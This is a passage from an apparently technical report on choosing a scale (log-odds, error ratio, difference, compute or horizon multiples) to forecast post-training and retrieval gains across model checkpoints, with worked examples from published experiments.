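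Several replies dispute what the crossover means. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. When they counted a solution only if another language model also judged its reasoning correct, the trained model outperformed the base model at every *k* up to 1,024. Luck probably explains only part of the crossover, though. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They also saw the crossover on programming tasks, where guessing is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

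Other work shows that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve new problems. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a base model that reads images solved none of the harder mazes in up to 512 attempts, while the trained version solved about 10% of those with two turns. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted a question as solved if any of a large number of attempts succeeded. After training, one model solved 48 questions it hadn't solved before, but no longer solved 175 that it had. (This model had already had some post-training before the comparison, so the result doesn't measure the full gap from a base model.) On a leg-counting puzzle, the trained version of a related model scored 28% with one attempt and 30% with 1,024, while the untrained version rose from 4% to 40%.

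Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to training for too long on problems the model can already solve. The slope of pass@k with respect to *p* is *k*(1 − *p*)^(*k*−1), which is practically zero at *k* = 256 once *p* reaches 1/8. More training on such a problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. Going from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised the average single-attempt score on two tests from 37.3% to only 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on the harder tests rose above the base model's score.

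The crossover therefore seems common under ordinary reinforcement learning but avoidable. It also depends on the kind of post-training. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's written solutions raised scores at both small and large *k*, and Wu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of solvable problems on all six benchmarks. A full post-training process usually mixes these methods, so the effect of reinforcement learning alone is a poor guide to the total gap in pass@k.

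### Turning a log-odds shift into a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimate it with a logistic curve. For a task of length *t* and a model with a 50% horizon of *h*,

logit(*p*) = β (ln *h* − ln *t*)

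where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If post-training adds δ to the log-odds at every length and leaves β unchanged, then

logit(*p*) = β (ln *h* − ln *t*) + δ = β ( ln(*h* *e*^(δ/β)) − ln *t* )

The new horizon is *h* × *e*^(δ/β). A steady log-odds shift is thus a steady multiple of the horizon, much as it was a steady multiple of compute, and once again the slope is in the exponent. (With base-2 logarithms of task length, which some analyses use, the multiple is *e*^(δ/β) with β replaced by β/ln 2.)

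The slope β can be calculated from a model's 50% and 80% horizons. Setting *p* to 80% gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses an 80% horizon that is a quarter of the 50% horizon, which makes β equal to 1. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which puts β between 0.77 and 1.0. With β in that range, a log-odds increase of 2.1 at every task length, the size of METR's GPT-4 gap, would multiply the horizon by 8 to 15.

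These figures also test the multi-step rule. If longer tasks differed from shorter ones only in having more steps, the length a model could complete with probability *q* would be ln *q* / ln *s* steps. Raising *s* from 0.90 to 0.95 would roughly double the horizon at every success rate, for example from 6.6 to 13.5 steps at 50%. The 80% horizon would always be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. The observed ratio is 17% to 25%, so success declines more gradually with length than the rule predicts. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

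If post-training changes the slope, the multiple by which the horizon grows depends on the chosen success rate. Suppose a base model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 1, and post-training raises the horizon to four hours but lowers β to 0.6. The 50% horizon grows by a factor of 4, but the 80% horizon grows from 15 minutes to 24 minutes, a factor of 1.6. Slopes this low appear in METR's fits. For example, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at little more than one hour.

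Some of these differences in slope are probably noise. METR found that a single slope for all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a separate slope for each model, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 11 of 12 measures. This is only indirect support for the simple conversion, because both analyses compare different released models rather than the base and post-trained versions of one model.

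The formula also requires difficulty to rise evenly with the logarithm of task length. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI models. A small δ could therefore raise a model's horizon from a few minutes to nearly half an hour, but would add much less to a horizon of an hour. Within the flat stretch, the log-odds shift is the safer number to carry over. METR warns on its page that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

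### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

A similar problem had already arisen in research on model scale, where some abilities seemed to be absent in small models and to appear abruptly in large ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring rule caused many of these jumps. Under exact matching, an answer of *L* tokens (the short pieces of text a model produces one at a time) scores only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability *s*, accuracy is roughly *s*^*L*. As *s* improves steadily, accuracy stays low for a long time and then rises steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the formula is an approximation because tokens are not independent.

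"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by the number of wrong tokens, and the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. A larger test set also showed that small models that had appeared to score zero were above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two metrics, exact matching and right-or-wrong marking of multiple-choice questions.

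Later work found jumps that remain after a change of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that checkpoints' performance on two multiple-choice exams began to rise at the same pre-training loss whether measured by accuracy or by the probability of the correct answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models that differed only in their random starting values still fell into two separate groups under a continuous measure of error. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists further tasks with breaks under continuous metrics, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation. Reversing the scoring rule removes one source of unevenness, but post-training could still produce a real jump at some checkpoint.

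A multiple-choice score can't be converted back into the probability a model gives the right option. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty of prediction to the wrong options, whose probabilities also affect the score. Suppose post-training raises the probability of the right option from 0.30 to 0.35. The answer changes from wrong to right if the most probable wrong option stays at 0.32, but not if it stays at 0.40. The gap therefore depends on how probability moves among all the options, which the share of correct answers doesn't show.

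| How the score is built | What to hold constant | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| All *L* steps must succeed | ln *p*₁ / ln *p*₀ | Steps fail independently, and post-training changes ln *s* by the same factor at each step |
| Share of steps that are correct | The gap for a single step, in any unit | Steps are equally hard; their number has no effect |
| Any of *k* attempts at one problem may succeed | ln(1−*p*₁) / ln(1−*p*₀) | Attempts are independent |
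| Pass@k averaged over a benchmark | No single ratio; work from the success rate on each problem | Enough attempts per problem to measure low success rates |
| Time horizon | The multiple *e*^(δ/β) | The slope stays the same, and difficulty rises evenly with log task length |
| Multiple choice, marked right or wrong | Nothing follows from the rule alone | The probabilities of the wrong options also matter |

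## Testing which scale keeps the gap steady, with five models worked through

A theory of how post-training works, or of how a benchmark combines steps, can suggest a scale, but only scores from several models can show whether the gap stays the same size on it. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) puts this kind of stability ahead of every other consideration in choosing a measure of effect. A doctor relies on it when applying a published effect to a new patient, as does a developer who applies a gap measured on other models to a new model.

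### The procedure

1. Score several checkpoints before and after elicitation. Use the same elicitation recipe, test items and inference budget (the tokens, attempts and tool calls a model may use) for all of them.
2. Calculate each checkpoint's gap on every scale under consideration.
3. Plot the gaps against the base scores, with one graph per scale. A steady gap gives a level line.
4. Leave out one checkpoint, average the other checkpoints' gaps on each scale, and use the average to forecast the missing elicited score. Convert every forecast to a percentage and compare the errors in percentage points.

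The checkpoints should all have the same recipe and the same number of attempts per question. Otherwise, a change in the gap could come from either of those rather than from the checkpoint. The base scores should also cover a wide range, because all the scales give similar forecasts when the scores are close together.

The forecasts are necessary because spreads in different units can't be compared directly. A standard deviation of 0.05 in log-odds, for example, is neither larger nor smaller than one of 2 percentage points. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, faced this problem when they compared differences, ratios and odds ratios across 64,929 medical meta-analyses. They used I², the percentage of the variation between trials that sampling error doesn't explain. I² was zero in 48% of the analyses that used differences and in about 56%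 of those that used either kind of ratio, so differences were the least steady measure overall. They treated this only as supporting evidence, because I² is itself uncertain, especially when there are few trials. Single meta-analyses can also vary more between scales than these overall figures suggest. *Empirical evidence about inconsistency among studies in a pair‐wise meta‐analysis* found cases in which I² was close to zero on one scale and extremely large on another.

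I² would be too uncertain to be useful with so few checkpoints. Forecast errors are simpler, and they measure what a developer cares about.

### Five models with and without retrieval

*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) has a table that suits this test. The researchers trained five base models with 5.64×10²¹ to 7.34×10²³ FLOP and tested them on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. They then tested them again with retrieval, in which a search system finds documents related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The documents came from the models' pre-training data.

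Retrieval is elicitation without further training. It stands in for post-training here because Fang and colleagues published both scores and the training compute for every model. It is an imperfect substitute because it can supply facts that a model never memorised and doesn't train the model to do anything new. The five models, which have 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, are also separate and fully trained rather than checkpoints from one run.

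The first three columns below come from their table, and the rest are calculated from the two scores. The last column also assumes a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 94.07%, which Fang and colleagues took from an earlier audit of MMLU.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Base score | With retrieval | Difference (points) | Success ratio | Error ratio | Log-odds shift | Corrected log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
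| 5.64×10²¹ | 48.73% | 60.63% | 11.9 | 1.24 | 0.768 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 1.90×10²² | 60.21% | 69.43% | 9.2 | 1.15 | 0.768 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 7.04×10²² | 66.23% | 74.10% | 7.9 | 1.12 | 0.767 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 1.74×10²³ | 71.07% | 77.75% | 6.7 | 1.09 | 0.769 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 7.34×10²³ | 76.33% | 81.86% | 5.5 | 1.07 | 0.766 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

For the smallest model, for example, the corrected odds rise from 23.73/45.34 to 35.63/33.44, a log-odds shift of 0.71.

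The difference in points more than halves from the smallest model to the largest. Both versions of the log-odds shift fall by about a third, with the corrected version falling mostly between the first two models. The error ratio barely changes, because retrieval removed about 23% of each model's errors, whether the model started with 51% of the answers wrong or 24%.

The columns can't be compared directly because a success ratio of 1, rather than 0, means no gain. When the ratio falls from 1.24 to 1.07, the proportional gain falls from 24% to 7%. The ratio itself drops only 14%, so it looks steadier than the difference, which drops 54%.

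### Two ways to calculate the compute multiple

Fang and colleagues also stated the gap as a multiple of training compute. They fitted an S-shaped reference curve to the five base scores:

score = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + *e*^(−0.7968 (log₁₀ *C* − 22.394)))

For each model, they found the compute at which this curve reaches the score with retrieval, then divided it by the compute the model actually used. The last column of the next table instead gives the corrected multiple, with both scores read off the curve.

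| Training compute (FLOP) | Base score | Base score on the curve | Published multiple | Multiple with both scores read off the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.64×10²¹ | 48.7% | 50.9% | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 1.90×10²² | 60.2% | 57.9% | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 7.04×10²² | 66.2% | 65.7% | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 1.74×10²³ | 71.1% | 70.8% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 7.34×10²³ | 76.3% | 77.7% | 2.9 | 4.0 |

The two sets of multiples differ because the published ones include each base model's distance from the curve. The second base model scored 2.3 points above the curve, which is what the curve predicts for 1.46 times its compute. Retrieval added a further factor of 4.9, and 1.46 × 4.9 gives the published 7.2. The largest base model scored 1.4 points below the curve, which is what the curve predicts for 73% of its compute, so its published multiple is 2.9 instead of 4.0.

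Fang and colleagues observed that the multiple rose at first and then fell to 2.88 at the largest scale. They took the rise as a sign that retrieval works better with better base models, and the fall as a sign of diminishing returns. If we read both scores off the curve, the early rise disappears and the multiple is nearly level over the three largest models. The rise therefore came from one base model that scored below the curve and another that scored above it, and the last part of the fall came from the largest model's low base score.

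### Forecasting a held-out model

We can test each scale by using the first four models to forecast the fifth model's score with retrieval. In log-odds, the four shifts average 0.405. The fifth model's base score of 76.33% has log-odds of 1.171, and adding the average gives 1.576, or 82.9%. The true score was 81.9%, so the forecast is 1.0 point too high. The next table gives each scale's error on this test and on the same test with the smallest model left out instead. We average the shifts on each scale itself, using a geometric mean for ratios and multiples.

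| Scale | Error for the largest model (points) | Error for the smallest model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Success ratio | +6.0 | −6.6 |
| Difference | +3.4 | −4.6 |
| Published compute multiple | +2.0 | −0.9 |
| Log-odds | +1.0 | −2.8 |
| Corrected log-odds | +0.8 | −3.6 |
| Error ratio | −0.04 | +0.01 |

Every scale except the error ratio gives too high a forecast for the largest model and too low a forecast for the smallest, because the gap on those scales shrinks as the base score rises. The success ratio and the difference give poor forecasts for both models. The order of the other scales depends on which model is left out. Corrected log-odds are slightly better than plain log-odds for the largest model and clearly worse for the smallest. The second column matters more to a developer who wants to apply the gap from a finished model to a weaker checkpoint.

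The published multiple forecasts from the fifth model's compute, not its base score, so the error includes the 1.4 points by which that model fell short of the curve. The test also understates this scale's error, because Fang and colleagues fitted the curve to all five models, including the one left out. Fitting a straight line in corrected log-odds to only the first four base scores raises the slope from 0.80 to 0.87 and the error from 2.0 points to 2.8. A multiple with both scores read off the curve avoids these problems and gives the same forecasts as corrected log-odds.

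The choice of scale matters less when the gap comes from a model with a similar base score. A forecast for the fifth model using only the fourth model's gap is off by 1.6 points with the success ratio, just over 1 point with the difference, and less than 0.3 points with either version of log-odds.

### How much the error ratio's success proves

An error of 0.04 points is suspiciously small. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error alone should give each error ratio a standard error of about 0.005 or more, yet the five ratios all lie within 0.003 of each other. The models answered the same questions, so they share part of that error, but some of the agreement is probably luck.

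The result also depends on two choices in the set-up. First, every model retrieved from the full collection of documents, although the smaller models had trained on only a fraction of it. When the smallest model retrieved from a random subset about the size of its own training data, it scored 59.0% instead of 60.6%. That would change its error ratio to 0.80 and its log-odds shift to 0.41. The same restriction should affect the largest model much less, because it had trained on most of the collection. With matched data, the error ratio would be less steady than in the table and the log-odds shift would be steadier.

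The second choice is which ceiling to use. The error ratio in the table uses 100%, which assumes that retrieval could have fixed every wrong answer. If faulty questions limit scores to 94.07%, retrieval could not have fixed some of them. With that lower ceiling, the share of headroom closed is no longer constant, rising from 26% for the smallest model to 31% for the largest. The forecast errors grow to 0.6 points for the largest model and 1.2 for the smallest, but they are still smaller than the errors from either version of log-odds.

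The same paper allows a rough check on a sixth model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. Fang and colleagues had it reason in writing before answering, and retrieval raised its score from 71.6% to 77.7%. The five base models' average gap predicts 78.2% by error ratio, 78.8% by log-odds, 79.8% by difference and 81.3% by success ratio. The predictions fall in the same order as for the largest base model, even though the sixth model had different training data and a different prompt.

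A constant error ratio also has a plausible mechanism. If the retrieved documents let a model correctly answer 23% of the questions it would otherwise get wrong, whatever its size, the error ratio stays the same, as in the Russian roulette example. Huitfeldt notes that the entomologist W. S. Abbott proposed an equivalent measure for insect sprays in 1925, which divides by the number of insects that would have survived without the spray.

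In the causal models of Huitfeldt and colleagues, this mechanism requires two strong assumptions. The treatment must never turn a success into a failure, and whatever makes it work in a particular case must be unrelated to the baseline. The first assumption may be roughly true of retrieval. In a comparison based on the smallest model, retrieval changed the answers to 28.1% of the questions for a net gain of about 12 points, so it can have turned at most 8% of the answers from right to wrong. Fang and colleagues thought that unhelpful documents did little harm because the model mostly ignored them.

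The second assumption is harder to believe. A strong model's remaining errors are probably on harder questions, so retrieval would probably fix a smaller share of them. But strong models may make better use of the documents they are given. Even if these two tendencies happened to cancel out over this range of models, there is no reason to expect the same of post-training.

For this method on this test, the five models are good evidence against the success ratio and the difference, and weaker evidence for preferring the error ratio to log-odds. Five models aren't enough to settle which scale to use.

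### The same test by subject

Fang and colleagues also split the scores into four groups of subjects and fitted a separate reference curve to each. The last two columns below show the results of repeating the forecast within each group, again predicting the largest model from the other four models.

| Subject group | Published multiples, smallest to largest model | Share of headroom closed | Error by log-odds (points) | Error by error ratio (points) |
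|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 6.8, 10.2, 5.2, 5.0, 3.5 | 22–23% | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| Humanities | 2.7, 3.3, 2.6, 2.4, 1.6 | 14–17% | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Social sciences | 3.4, 4.4, 4.1, 3.4, 2.2 | 24–28% | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Other | 9.8, 13.8, 8.8, 7.5, 6.5 | 29–31% | +1.0 | −0.2 |

The error ratio again gives good forecasts within a group, though log-odds do slightly better in the social sciences. No scale keeps the gap steady between groups. The average multiple is 2.4 in the humanities and 9.0 in the "other" group, a bigger difference than between the smallest and largest models in any single group. Applying the "other" group's error ratio to the largest model's humanities score gives a forecast of 85.0%, but the true score was 81.7%. A developer who wants a forecast for one subject should measure the gap on that subject.

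The scale can change which subject group seems to benefit more. Fang and colleagues concluded from compute multiples that retrieval helped more in STEM (5.8 on average) than in the social sciences (3.4). But retrieval closed a larger share of the headroom in the social sciences for all five models. Most of this disagreement comes from the reference curves. Ten times the compute raises the corrected log-odds by 0.96 in the social sciences and 0.74 in STEM, so the same gain in log-odds corresponds to a smaller compute multiple in the social sciences.

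### Noise that makes a steady gap appear to shrink

Plotting gaps against base scores can produce a downward slope even when the true gap is constant. Suppose a checkpoint would average 25% before post-training and 40% after it, over many repeated tests. If a lucky test gives a base score of 29%, the gap appears to be 11 points, and if an unlucky one gives 21%, it appears to be 19. An error that raises the base score shrinks the measured gap, and vice versa, so high base scores tend to go with small gaps.

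If the true gap is constant and the errors in the two scores are independent, the expected slope is

false slope = −(error variance) / (error variance + variance of the true base scores)

With 100 tasks and a success rate near 25%, a score has a standard error of 4.3 points. If the checkpoints' true base scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, this error alone would make the gap appear to shrink by 5.4 points for every 10-point rise in the base score (a slope of −0.54). The error also distorts the gap on the other scales.

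Medical researchers have made this mistake. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) write in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* that many trials reported that blood-pressure drugs worked better in patients with very high blood pressure, but the pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis. In the extreme case where two measurements are unrelated but equally variable, the correlation between the first measurement and the change is −1/√2, or about −0.71.

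The cure is to test each base model twice, using one score for the horizontal axis and the other to calculate the gap. An error in one then has no effect on the other. As Chiolero and colleagues point out, this still leaves noise on the horizontal axis, which flattens the slope, so a real decline will look shallower than it is. If only one base score is available, the slope can be corrected directly. Let *k* be the share of the variance in measured base scores that comes from error:

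corrected slope = (measured slope + *k*) / (1 − *k*)

In the example above, *k* is 0.54, so the corrected slope is zero. Chiolero and colleagues tested this correction, which they attribute to Blomqvist, on simulated measurements of 500 children. The correction gave the right answer on average when *k* was accurate, but when *k* was too low, some of the false slope remained.

None of this explains the shrinking gap in Fang and colleagues' data. Their base scores have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the standard error on a test as long as MMLU is about 0.4. With those values, the false slope would be about −0.002, but the measured slope is −0.23.

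Shared noise matters more for forecasts about individual problems, where each success rate comes from a limited number of attempts. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* measured how much separate reinforcement learning runs agree about which rarely solved problems improve. That agreement caps the correlation any predictor could be expected to reach. The cap was 0.89 for one base model and 0.90 for the other when every gain was calculated from the same base estimate. With separate base samples, it fell to 0.80 and 0.84, because some of the apparent agreement had come from subtracting the same error each time.

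In the same study, the correlation between the base success rate and the gain was −0.79 among problems that one base model solved more than half the time, and close to zero among problems it solved less often. The researchers sampled the base model at least 64 times per problem, so noise probably can't explain the −0.79, most of which likely reflects a lack of headroom.

### Changes in size and changes in sign

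In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other, so a gap that varies between checkpoints is an interaction between elicitation and checkpoint. Some interactions disappear when the scale changes. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example. On a 100-kilometre trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. The two increases are equal in kilometres per hour but not in hours per kilometre.

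No scale that preserves the order of the scores can remove a change in the gap's sign. If post-training raises one checkpoint from 20% to 35% and lowers another from 60% to 55%, the first gap is positive and the second is negative on every such scale, so they can't be equal. Some published studies report that post-training lowers scores. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) describes a similar reversal in medicine. Women who had used one type of hormone therapy had 1.54 times the endometrial cancer risk of non-users if they were of normal weight, but 0.67 times the risk if they were obese.

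A change in the order of the checkpoints has the same consequence. If checkpoint A scores below checkpoint B before post-training and above it afterwards, A has gained more than B on every scale. The two checkpoints in *No Second Run* switch order this way, but a reversal that small can easily be noise. Berrington de González and Cox recommend a formal test before treating any reversal as real.

If no gap changes sign and the checkpoints keep their order, some scale will make the gap exactly constant, because one can always stretch or compress parts of the range until the gaps match. Fang and colleagues' five models meet both conditions, so the existence of such a scale is not evidence about how retrieval works. The scale has to be chosen on grounds other than the data it is meant to explain, or it has to predict scores that were not used to choose it. The people who use it should also be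 able to interpret it. Berrington de González and Cox consider it a mistake to remove an interaction by measuring effects on a scale that is very hard to interpret.

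## Published results across checkpoints and tasks

The retrieval experiment favoured the error ratio, but it involved no training. Several research groups have come closer to a developer's situation by applying the same post-training to models that differ mainly in how much pre-training they had. Few of these groups published both the base and post-trained scores for every model. The most complete set of scores comes from models that solve Rubik's Cubes.

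### The same reinforcement learning on 41 models

Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained small Transformers on 2×2 and 3×3 Rubik's Cubes. Pre-training taught the models to predict a cube's colours after a series of random moves. Supervised fine-tuning then taught them to write out solutions, and reinforcement learning rewarded the solutions that worked. For each cube size, the researchers trained 41 models, varying pre-training from none to five passes over the full data and keeping fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the same. The published scores begin after fine-tuning, so the gap in this experiment is the gain from reinforcement learning alone.

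The table shows six of the 2×2 models. The first two columns come from the paper, and the rest are calculations from those scores.

| Before RL | After RL | Difference (points) | Success ratio | Headroom closed | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.2% | 0.29 |
| 2.0% | 3.7% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2% | 0.63 |
| 4.7% | 15.5% | 10.8 | 3.3 | 11% | 1.31 |
| 7.7% | 24.9% | 17.2 | 3.2 | 19% | 1.38 |
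| 10.3% | 31.5% | 21.2 | 3.1 | 24% | 1.39 |
| 12.9% | 37.7% | 24.8 | 2.9 | 28% | 1.41 |

Of the 41 models, 32 scored at least 4.6% before reinforcement learning. Among these, the gain ranged from 10 to 25 points and the share of headroom closed from 11% to 28%. The log-odds shift stayed between 1.26 and 1.45, and the success ratio between 2.9 and 3.4. The error ratio hardly moved in the retrieval experiment, but it was much less consistent across these models.

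Gupta and colleagues' main result is that models with a better internal picture of the cube gained more from reinforcement learning. They measured the quality of this picture by training simple classifiers to predict the colour of each square from the model's internal activity. With the seven weakest 2×2 models left out, the classifiers' accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain in points. Most of this pattern disappears when the gain is measured in log-odds, because reinforcement learning multiplied the odds of success by about 4 in all 32 models. The models with a better picture started from a higher score, where the same shift in log-odds adds more points.

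Odds and success rates are almost equal at low scores, so these models can't show whether log-odds or the success ratio is the better scale. A stronger model can. Gupta and colleagues also published scores for a 2×2 model that had more fine-tuning but the same reinforcement learning. They reported them by difficulty, and weighting them by the number of positions gives an overall score of 31.1% before reinforcement learning and 67.6% after it. The average gaps of the 32 weaker models give these forecasts for the second score:

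| Scale | Forecast (true score 68%) |
|---|---|
| Success ratio | 96% |
| Log-odds | 64% |
| Difference | 51% |
| Error ratio | 46% |

The log-odds forecast is too low by less than 4 points, even though the new model started more than twice as high as any of the 32. Selection may explain part of this error, since the researchers reported this model for having the best result in its series.

### Why the weakest models show opposite patterns

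The correlation between the gain in points and the score before reinforcement learning was +0.97 among the seven weakest 2×2 models and −0.91 among the seven weakest 3×3 models.

The correlation is positive because the weakest models have too few successes to learn from. Gupta and colleagues used GRPO, which has the model attempt each position several times (eight in this case) and reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. If all eight attempts fail, they get the same reward, so none is reinforced. If every position were equally hard, a model with success rate *p* would succeed at least once in a fraction 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸ of the groups. That is 0.8% of groups for a model that scores 0.1%, 15% for one that scores 2%, and 67% for one that scores 12.9%. Among the seven weakest 2×2 models, which scored between 0 and 2%, those at the bottom of the range gained nothing and those at the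 top gained nearly 2 points.

The weakest 3×3 model already scored 12%, which by the same calculation gives a success in 64% of the groups, so it had plenty to learn from. The gain fell from 6.4 points for that model to 4.6 points for the one that scored 24%. Gupta and colleagues attribute the fall to headroom, since a weaker model has more failures left to fix. The scores partly support this, because six of the seven models in this range closed about 7% of their headroom. But headroom cannot explain why the gain then rose again, to about 6 points for models that scored 38%, because headroom kept shrinking.

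The negative correlation may not hold for the 3×3 puzzle in general. The results for the 41 models cover only positions up to 11 moves from the solution. In a separate experiment with positions up to 20 moves away and longer reinforcement learning, a model without pre-training gained less (14.7% to 16.9%) than a stronger, pre-trained one (23.5% to 27.9%).

A correlation near 1 or −1 is therefore weak evidence for choosing a scale when it comes from a few models with similar scores. The −0.91 correlation describes a change of less than 2 points in the gain. The +0.97 correlation is more useful as a warning that reinforcement learning can have almost no effect below some starting score. On the 2×2 puzzle, that threshold was between 2% and 5%. On any scale, the gap measured on a finished model would badly overestimate the gain for a checkpoint below the threshold.

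### Easy and hard positions on the same test

The scores by difficulty for the stronger 2×2 model show how its gap varied within a single test. The last four columns are again calculated from the published scores.

| Moves from solution | Before RL | After RL | Difference (points) | Success ratio | Headroom closed | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.4% | 94.7% | −2.7 | 0.97 | errors doubled | −0.74 |
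| 6 | 85.6% | 89.2% | 3.6 | 1.04 | 25% | 0.33 |
| 7 | 61.2% | 77.2% | 16.0 | 1.3 | 41% | 0.76 |
| 8 | 35.1% | 67.3% | 32.2 | 1.9 | 50% | 1.34 |
| 9 | 15.8% | 63.8% | 48.0 | 4.0 | 57% | 2.24 |
| 10 | 1.8% | 48.5% | 46.7 | 27 | 48% | 3.94 |

The gap in log-odds was nearly constant across models, but within this model it grows from 0.33 to 3.94 as positions get harder. For positions at least seven moves from the solution, the share of headroom closed is the steadiest measure. Reinforcement learning made success depend much less on difficulty, so it did more than add the fixed amount of ability that the Rasch model assumes.

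The steady shift between models is therefore a property of the benchmark as a whole, with its particular mix of easy and hard positions. About 85% of the test positions are eight or nine moves from the solution. A test with more positions at seven moves would have had a smaller gap in log-odds. A developer who measures the gap on one version of a test can expect an error when applying it to an easier or harder version, even with the same puzzle and training.

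The model solved 16 fewer of the 608 positions five moves from the solution. A large overall gain can obscure a loss on the easy part of a test.

### Reinforcement learning on early checkpoints

The evidence from language models is less complete, but some of it comes from checkpoints of a single run. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pre-trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the checkpoint's single-attempt score on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. This is a gain of 16 points, a success ratio of 9 or a log-odds shift of 2.4. Because the base score is so low, rounding it noticeably affects the ratio and the shift. A base score of 1.5% would give a ratio of 12 and a shift of 2.7, while 2.5% would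 give a ratio of 7 and a shift of 2.1.

The comparison also depends on the prompts. The base checkpoint's prompts included eight worked examples before each question, because it couldn't reliably follow the question format, while the trained model's prompts included none. Part of the gap may therefore reflect better formatting, which the training also rewarded.

More seriously, the 18% comes from a favourable random seed, the number that sets the random choices in a training run. With another seed, the same checkpoint gained almost nothing on a single attempt, and its pass@32 fell. Its reward on held-out training problems reached only 10%, all of it for correct formatting. The two runs had nearly identical training rewards, so the developer would have seen no warning during training. The problem affected some checkpoints from 4 billion tokens onward but had disappeared by 10 billion. Before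 that point, a checkpoint's gap can depend on the seed, so a single number from a finished model cannot represent the range of possible gaps.

Pre-training data also changed the gap. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model started higher than the smaller model but gained no more points than it did from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the smaller model's pre-training substantially increased its gain. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher base pass@k generally had a higher pass@k after training. This supports using the base score as a predictor, but it doesn't help choose between the scales, because a rising relationship is compatible with any of them.

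### Pre-training loss as a predictor

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the question with chess, which requires little enough compute to allow many complete training runs. They pre-trained language models on records of human games and fine-tuned them on synthetic lines of analysis. They then used reinforcement learning on puzzles that count as solved only if every move is right. Their main analysis covers 36 runs with models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

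On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the score after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning rose exponentially as pre-training loss fell. The exponential curve explained 70% of the variance in that score, and a straight line explained 51%. After reinforcement learning with 10²⁰ FLOP, a similar curve explained 98% of the variance. Pre-training loss therefore predicted the score after reinforcement learning better than it predicted the score before it.

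Part of this difference comes from the method. The second curve has an extra constant, and each of its data points is itself a fitted value based on many measurements during a run, which removes noise. Even so, it suggests a weakness in adding a gap to a measured base score, because the forecast inherits all the noise in that score. When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted its scores from its pre-training loss, model size and number of tokens, the typical error was about 1 point. (These scores were low, so 1 point is a larger relative error than it sounds.)

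The two fitted curves also give a rough estimate of the gap. At a pre-training loss of 0.55, they give scores of 6% before reinforcement learning and 14% after it. At a loss of 0.50, they give 10% and 24%. The gain rises from 8 to 14 points, the success ratio is 2.3 at both losses, and the log-odds shift rises from 0.90 to 1.02. As with the 2×2 cube, the gap in points grows with the starting score, while the ratio and the log-odds shift change little. This evidence is weaker than pairs of measured scores, particularly because the first curve fits only moderately well.

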